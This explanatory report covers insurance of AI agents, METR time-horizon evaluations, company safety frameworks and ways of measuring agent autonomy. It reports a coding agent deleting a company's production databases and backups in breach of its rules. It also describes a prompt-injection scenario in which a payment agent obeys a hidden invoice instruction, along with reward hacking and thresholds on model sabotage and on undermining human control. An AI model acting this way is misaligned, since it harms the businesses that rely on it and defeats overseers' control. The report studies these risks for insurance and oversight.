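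Insuraviews, a company that tracks regulatory filings, analysed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents, published the findings in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the primary policy. A business could have cover for the first million dollars of a claim and none above that. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings. Regulators had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%. They rejected some because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI adequately.

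These figures measure preparation more than use, because insurers often file a form to keep it available and then attach it only to policies they consider risky. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, made the much bolder forecast that 95% of insurers would immediately use the ISO exclusions. The forecast appears in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, along with the expectation that the exclusions would create strong demand for Testudo's product.

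### Absolute exclusions

The insurer W. R. Berkley uses a much broader definition in form PC 51380, its "absolute" AI exclusion. The form is for directors' and officers' liability, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. E&O insurance covers claims that a business made a mistake in its professional work. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition includes generative systems "without limitation", meaning as an example, so a system doesn't have to create content to qualify.

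Gale traces most of this text to the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, and notes that even a statistical model might meet it. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation given on 21 April to the Lloyd's Market Association, includes the same definition, word for word, as a specimen. The association represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Hopkins works at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and the specimen is not a clause issued by the association.

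Hopkins also showed the EU AI Act's definition, which the specimen follows closely. But the specimen leaves out the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and the reference to adapting after deployment. This probably makes little difference to which systems it covers, because the Act's autonomy test excludes only fully manual ones. But it means the insurer does not have to prove any autonomy, so a policyholder could not argue that an agent fell outside the definition because a clerk confirmed each of its actions.

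Other definitions in the presentation would have very different effects. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, calls AI "a technology that is autonomous", which makes autonomy the only test. A study by the Lloyd's Market Association defines AI as automated software that generates "information outputs" from a statistical model. An insurer that used this definition might have to argue about whether opening a valve is an information output.

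#### What the absolute exclusion covers

The specimen exclusion in the presentation also matches the published passages of Berkley's form. It excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its examples include AI-generated content, promises made by a chatbot, inadequate AI training, and products or services that incorporate AI. The list doesn't mention agents, but it isn't exhaustive, and running an agent is a use of AI.

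Suppose an accountancy firm uses the payment agent to pay a client's suppliers. The agent pays the wrong one, and the client sues. The claim arises out of the use of AI, so the absolute exclusion applies, whether the agent acted alone or an accountant approved the payment.

The exclusion can also apply when the policyholder uses no AI. If a fraudster sends the firm an AI-generated invoice and an accountant pays it, the client's claim arises out of someone else's use of AI. The exclusion lists failure to detect content from a third party's AI as an example. But if the firm's software follows a fixed rule and pays a thousand wrong suppliers, the exclusion probably does not apply, because the software doesn't infer anything.

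The next table compares these definitions with three others that Gale examined. It assumes that an agent built on a language model causes a loss by acting, without producing harmful content, and that the policy would otherwise cover the loss.

| Wording | What the definition tests | Is the loss excluded? | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO forms | Whether a trained system can create content or responses | Probably, though a court could limit the exclusion to harmful content | Fixed-rule software; perhaps trained systems that only classify or control |
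| Berkley's form and the specimen | Whether a system infers how to generate outputs | Yes | Fixed-rule software |
| Cincinnati Financial | Similar, but apparently only where the system generates synthetic content | Unclear | AI that scores or decides without generating content |
| Frederick Mutual | "anything that uses artificial intelligence" | Probably | Hard to say, because the definition is circular |
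| Philadelphia Insurance, since withdrawn | The content that an AI tool generates, not the tool | Only if the agent's command counts as content | Harm from actions |

None of these five definitions depends on whether a human approved the act. According to the Insuraviews presenters, some insurers' filings list "autonomous agents" as a kind of generative AI, alongside language models and image generators. That wording would make clear that an agent built on a language model is generative AI, but it would also create a new dispute over which products are autonomous agents, unless the form defined the term.

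### Cyber insurance and the authorised agent

Even without an AI exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover an AI agent's mistake, because the loss may fall outside the insuring agreement. These policies commonly pay for investigations, data recovery, lost business and legal costs, but often only after a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". An agent usually has valid login details and permission to be in the system, so its mistake may not count as either.

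In *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis gives the example of a company that gives an autonomous system access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The system exploits a flaw, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has lost control of its data, but nobody broke in. Coverage could depend on whether the policy requires an intruder or only a data breach.

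In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The incident involved no attacker or malware. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, in breach of its safety rules. The most recent surviving copy of the data was three months old.

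Whether the PocketOS agent's access was unauthorised depends on how the policy defines the term. The token allowed the deletion, but the agent's instructions apparently did not, so an insurer would rely on the technical permissions and a policyholder on the instructions. If the policy defines unauthorised access as access by someone without valid credentials, the insurer has the better argument. The policyholder's argument is stronger if the definition also covers using a system beyond what its owner allowed. The parties would then need the permission settings and instructions from the day of the deletion to establish what the agent was authorised to do.

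Morgan Lewis suggests that policies may need to separate the technology from the resulting harm. Cyber cover could still apply when an agent causes a recognised event, such as a data breach or network interruption, but might not when an agent makes a poor decision within its authority. The payment agent's €480 transfer falls into the second category because the company had allowed the agent to pay that amount and the bank's systems worked correctly.

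Adding AI to the definition of a security failure does not necessarily solve this problem. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition announced an endorsement for "AI security events", in which AI causes a failure of computer systems' security (Coalition 2024). This makes it clear that an AI can be the attacker, but the endorsement still requires a security failure. AXA XL's endorsement covers data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act, which are mostly problems for companies that develop models.

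Attacks on agents are harder to classify. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice, and a company's payment agent follows it and sends money to the criminal's account. This prompt injection involves a malicious outsider, but one who never logged in to anything. The company might claim under a crime policy instead, which often covers fraudulent instructions. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under such a policy. The company would also need to know whether a policy written for employees who are deceived also applies to an AI agent.

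### Affirmative cover

Several companies now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI failures. It can pay out when an AI system performs badly, even without a security breach. The events that trigger a payout differ considerably between products.

Armilla sells liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's. The policy covers damage from an AI system's underperformance, critical errors or hallucinations, and Armilla also lists "AI Agent Failures" in its public materials. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover, linked to an audit against its own standard for agents. It says publicly that it covers agents' hallucinations, data leaks and intellectual property infringements. Apollo's ibott syndicate at Lloyd's insures autonomous and agentic systems, including through a facility for Uber's self-driving rides.

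Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, works more like a product guarantee. A vendor promises its customers a measurable level of performance, for example that a fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re backs the promise. The guarantee applies if the detector misses that level, so nobody has to decide whether it acted autonomously. This suits systems that make thousands of similar decisions, but it would be less useful to a company whose agent performs very well all year except for one disastrous transfer.

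Testudo's policy covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Big “I”, its property damage cover requires "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs". A tenant who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a boiler has relied on an output. If an AI agent controlling the heating opens a valve itself, it is less obvious that anyone has relied on an output, though the valve's control software has arguably interacted with one.

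#### The missing definition of an agent

No public policy form appears to define "AI agent" or autonomous action. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the full wordings of Armilla's policy and of the AI endorsement sold by Vouch, an insurer of start-ups, are not readily available. Private contracts may contain a definition, but until insurers publish one, buyers comparing products have to rely largely on sales descriptions.

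Trout and colleagues offer a definition in their report, though not as policy wording. They describe agents as AI systems that receive high-level instructions in natural language, form plans and take consequential actions "with limited or no human oversight". If an insurer copied this into an affirmative policy, a company's system might no longer count as an agent if a clerk had to check every payment, and the company could then lose cover when the clerk missed an error. They ask ISO and the Lloyd's Market Association to publish model definitions, exclusions and triggers for AI.

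Zhu's proposals depend more on what an agent may change than on how closely someone watches it. He distinguishes information risk, which comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, which comes from what it does. One of his illustrative clauses limits cover to listed AI systems and functions, including their approved tools, connections and permissions to change outside systems. For the payment agent, the list could include the bank login and the €500 limit. If the company raised the limit to €5,000 without telling the insurer, it might lose cover for payments above €500.

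This clause would give insurers and customers a fact they can check. Its main weakness, as Zhu notes, is that an overly narrow list could cancel cover after an ordinary model update. He pairs the list with a broad trigger that includes an unintended "decision, action, omission", so the insurer would check the agent's authority before examining its conduct. Zhu also wants policies to require logs, approval records and model histories, because without them the company may be unable to show which permissions the agent had or what it did.

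#### Limits on the amount and the kind of loss

Even when a policy covers the type of failure that occurred, it may pay only part of the loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a cyber programme with a total limit of $5 million that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies also exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers at once. Insurers usually rely on their customers' losses being largely independent, but Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause agents at thousands of companies to make the same mistake.

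Several policies may also each cover part of the same event. Chaucer, an insurer, and Armilla sell a combined product, Vanguard AI, which sets rules in advance for dividing a loss between cyber, technology and AI cover. These rules could spare a customer from waiting while two insurers argue over whether an agent's error was a security failure.

### What insurers claim to cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this market. It compares 55 AI threats with a total of 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmatively covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They used insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, and did not examine executed policies.

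Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no public position. Of the other 461, 53% were coded as affirmative, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. AIUC's product was coded as affirmative for 44 threats, Coalition's AI cyber endorsement for 41, Armilla's liability policy for 30, Testudo's for 22, Apollo ibott for 16 and Munich Re's aiSure for 12. Most of Apollo ibott's 16 concerned autonomous and agentic action. Berkley's PC 51380 excluded 39 threats.

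Ten of the threats are specific to agents and come from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. They include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse and "rogue agents". Leung and colleagues coded both Armilla and AIUC as affirmatively covering all ten. But no product expressly covered or excluded what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The payment agent has all three if it can see the company's accounts, read suppliers' invoices and send emails. An insurer might therefore advertise cover for a hijacked agent without addressing the combination that made the hijacking possible.

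The affirmative figures are probably too high, because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might add conditions. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count an upper bound. For example, coverage under Coalition's 2024 announcement still required a failure of computer security, and an agent that misuses a tool with valid credentials might not meet that condition.

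The coders read the ISO exclusions much more narrowly than the advertisements. They recorded only three threats as excluded because they counted only those that the published wording directly captures, though they expect the exclusions to apply more widely in practice. This difference makes the market look more willing to insure AI than it may be. The percentages also give each product equal weight, even though the ordinary cyber policies of all the large insurers share one column and a start-up's new policy has its own.

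The number of products that cover a threat also doesn't show how often it causes incidents. A companion study by some of the same researchers compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered model drift, in which a system's performance declines as real-world data changes, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incident records may miss drift because companies seldom announce that a model has slowly become less accurate. The records also don't show what each incident cost, which an insurer would need to set a price.

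## Safety evaluations

Safety evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks, let it work without help and record how often it succeeds. AI developers use the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The results also provide some of the information an insurer would need to estimate how often an AI agent is likely to fail and to price insurance for it.

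The best-known result of this kind is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The hours measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains the method, warns against reading them as the length of time an agent can run unattended. When an agent succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

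### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. Most of the tasks used for its figures for early 2026 come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The professionals are new to the project, so an employee who knew it would probably be faster. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

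The model attempts each task six times. Software called a scaffold gives it tools and manages each step until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or on how much text it can process. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without properly doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. It can be written like this:

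p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as from ten to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

### A worked example

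METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 for METR's original tasks. At that slope, the odds of failure rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, each time a task's length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 50% of 27-hour tasks and about 35% of 54-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 27 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours.

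A company would want its payment agent to succeed much more often than that. At a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of eight minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With the same 50% horizon of 27 hours, a slope of 0.4 would give an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and a slope of 0.8 would give 8.1 hours. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) cautions that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures, because a single curve with two parameters produces both. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can become flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique of METR's statistics, argues that the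 published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the tasks that GPT-5 always failed would gain little by letting it try again.

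### METR's results in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's results on a new, harder set of tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

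At that pace, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, so a legal threshold set in hours could soon be out of date. For example, if a contract defines an autonomous system as one whose model has a horizon above 40 hours, the definition might cover no public model at signing but cover the leading ones about two months later.

METR also added judgment tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR staff rated the designs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR still didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

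METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, called this kind of work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". To time a single very long task, METR would have to pay several experts for a week or more, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore describes the kind of work that is easiest to score, and it relies heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

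### How precise the figures are

METR needed new tasks partly because models had become too good at the old ones. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old set. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

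The choice of statistical method also matters more as fewer tasks remain difficult for models. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

Another source of error is the human timings, which METR's standard analysis treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new tasks had an error of this size, the true value of a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

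Human working time is also an uneven scale for measuring how difficult a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty rises with human time, using results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

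METR's data are thus better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model has crossed a threshold. A law or policy that depended on one model's exact time horizon would be easy to dispute in court.

### Autonomy in company safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. None of the thresholds below is a time horizon. The first versions of the frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, all treated autonomy as a danger. One concern was that a model might acquire money or computing power and keep copies of itself running without human help.

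The companies have since made automated AI research their main test. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could help build a more capable one, and dangerous capabilities might then appear before anyone has prepared for them. Autonomy alone is a weaker sign of danger, since a model can work alone for a week on something harmless.

Companies revise these documents often. The table uses OpenAI's version of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026.

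| Company | Threshold | Does it name autonomy? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High self-improvement: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No | Stronger security, to prevent theft or misuse of the model |
| OpenAI | Critical self-improvement: fully automated AI research, or a sustained fivefold speed-up | No | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
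| Anthropic | Automated research: the model can replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams | No | A public risk report on the danger and the safeguards |
| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage: people rely heavily on the model, and it has access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act alone and deceive | Yes, as one element | A public risk report, including the evidence that the model won't attempt sabotage |
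| Google DeepMind | Research acceleration or automation: AI progress speeds up substantially, or the model can replace any of Google's AI research teams | No | Stronger security, and a reasoned safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Instrumental reasoning: the model could secretly undermine human control | No | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning, as a first safeguard |

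OpenAI still lists "long-range autonomy" and self-replication as research categories. It has set no thresholds for them, so a high score on either triggers no specific safeguard. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closest to using a time horizon, with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place by the time a model reached that checkpoint. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities.

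Anthropic's sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends partly on the model's authority. The same model could be below the threshold as a chatbot and above it as an agent with access to Anthropic's training code. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold depends on what has happened to the pace of research, so the company can't determine from model tests alone whether the threshold has been met.

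Evaluators often divide self-replication into component skills and test each in an isolated computer system. A model might pass several of these tests without being able to combine the skills. The tests also can't fully show how well outside companies, such as cloud providers, would detect and stop self-replication.

#### Evidence about automated research

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined whether the model could automate AI research. METR considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate the research. METR based these conclusions partly on a test and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

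METR later got much more access to Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to three times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

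These numbers are close to a threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which concerned AI progress at twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024. METR's range includes values above and below the threshold, and its "historical rate" may refer to a different period. Outsiders can't determine whether progress reached the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

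### What a score leaves out

A time horizon measures capability, so a buyer can't infer from it what the operator permits an agent to do. If the software firm gave the payment agent a model with a horizon ten times longer, the agent could still pay no more than €500 without the clerk's approval.

A score also depends on the tools in the test. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it to avoid failures that have little to do with the model's ability. A customer's version may have fewer tools and worse instructions, or a bank login that METR's tests never included. The time horizon therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and an insurer would need to know how closely that setup resembles the customer's.

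METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a payment agent that processes invoices all year is repeating a very short task. If an invoice takes a person five minutes, the curve in the worked example predicts that the agent will fail on about seven in every thousand. This is only an illustration, since METR's tasks don't include invoices and the curve is least reliable at such high success rates. But errors at that rate would explain why a company could need a clerk's approval even with a very capable model.

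An action can be dangerous without being difficult. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases in nine seconds, and a model with a short time horizon could have done it too with the same access token. Long time horizons matter more for harm that takes planning, such as working through a company's network over several days.

METR's tests are also tidier than most work. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Studies of real use have had similar results. For example, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

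### What a result obliges anyone to do

METR can't order a company to delay a model, and a longer time horizon doesn't automatically create a legal duty. If a result shows a model has crossed a threshold in a company's own framework, the company has to decide whether to accept the result and which safeguards are good enough. However, California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if a large developer breaks the framework it published under that law, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to evaluate models with systemic risk.

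The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards.

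It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

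By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

None of these deadlines depends on what a model can do, so they apply equally to companies with and without dangerous models. A company could also hire auditors a month before it has any minimum standards for them to audit against, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. Auditors could examine permissions and approval rules as well as test scores, but the published commitments do not require this.

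A company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise but faces no legal penalty under the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. To make them enforceable, the government would have to specify what an auditor must examine and what a company must do if it fails the audit.

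## Measures of autonomy in deployed agents

Some researchers measure how independently a deployed agent works by classifying the role it leaves to its user, while others read its code. AI companies can also count events in their own products. These methods can produce different results for the same agent, partly because they rely on evidence held by different companies.

### Levels based on the user's role

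*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by what their users still have to do:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice or preferences. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
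- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise influence its work.

Suppose the software firm also sells the payment agent to a bakery. The bakery's bookkeeper opens each invoice, decides when to pay it and has the agent fill in the transfer form, so the agent is at level 1. At the original company, the agent chooses which invoices to pay and asks a clerk only about those above €500, which puts it at level 4. Both agents run on the same model and have the same time horizon.

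Some agents don't fit any level well, because the scale combines who plans the work with who approves it. If the payment agent chose the invoices but a clerk confirmed every transfer, its planning would suggest level 4 and the approvals level 1.

The levels have nevertheless caught on. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for companies that build their own agents, adopts them and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to classify 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. It places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, customers design an agent at level 1 or 2, but it often runs at levels 3 to 5 once they deploy it.

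A single product can also span several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues put OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but the customer can change this, and an agent triggered by a data change can run without approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes a way to test an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it falls short, a user gives it more help in each round, starting with approvals and then advice, until it passes. An outside body could use the results to issue an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment.

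This test finds the least help an agent needs, which may differ from the supervision its operator requires. If the payment agent can handle every invoice correctly by itself, it would pass the first round at level 5, unless the testers left the €500 approval rule on. Without that rule, the test mostly measures capability again.

### Reading an agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and controls the order of its steps. Because this doesn't require running the agent, it costs less than a live test and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage.

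"Measuring AI Agent Autonomy" rates the code that runs an agent as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. Two of them, the actions the agent can take and the environment in which it runs, concern its possible impact. An agent that can only converse gets the lowest rating for actions, and one that can execute any code gets the highest. The other three concern oversight. They are how tightly the developer has fixed the workflow, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it does. In AutoGen, the open-source framework studied in the paper, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only about when to stop.

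Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. They gave eight the highest rating for actions and put seven in the category for agents that never consult the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. This low agreement is a serious weakness for assessing potential damage, because the actions an agent can take largely determine the damage it can do.

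The rating for human involvement can also mislead. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that consulted a person and others that didn't, yet they received opposite ratings. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer depends on what the person is approving. Reviewers can tell from the code that an agent waits for an answer, but not whether the person answering understands the question.

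Regulators and other outsiders can count the tools available to agents without a company's cooperation or access to its code. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show whether an agent ever called a given tool. They also measure what agents can affect rather than how independently they work, which Stein says depends on how people configure them. Stein tried the method in a project with the UK's financial authorities.

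In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose training probes on a model's internal activity to measure how rigidly it holds preferences, how readily it proceeds without asking and how persistently it pursues a goal. They had not yet tested the idea. Even if the probes work, they would give the same reading whether or not the model's operator had capped its payments at €500.

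### Records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public data on agents in use. Anthropic analysed whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. It also sampled nearly a million tool calls from other companies' products that use its models, but it could not reliably link those calls into sessions.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January that figure had risen to over 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and changes to the product also contributed. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes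 the same unsupervised work sooner.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

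Among the tool calls from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a human as involved when none was, so the 73% is probably too high. The 0.8% could give a false sense of safety because it counts individual calls rather than whole jobs. If the payment agent made 50 calls to read, check and pay each invoice, only 2% of its calls would be irreversible, even though every job would end with a transfer that the company might not get back.

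#### Newer figures

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Who makes the decisions seems closer to what most people mean by autonomy than how many minutes an agent runs, though measuring it still relies on a model's classification of each session.

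OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of people using its coding agent, Codex, in May 2026 gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% had delegated a task of more than eight hours. A model estimated these times. The figures are a better measure of the size of the tasks users delegate than of how independently the agent works, because a user who delegates an eight-hour task might also check every step.

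### Approvals that nobody reads

All these methods can record that a person approved an action, but a person can approve without looking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that they approved without looking, since most requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to scrutinise some decisions much more than others.

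Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

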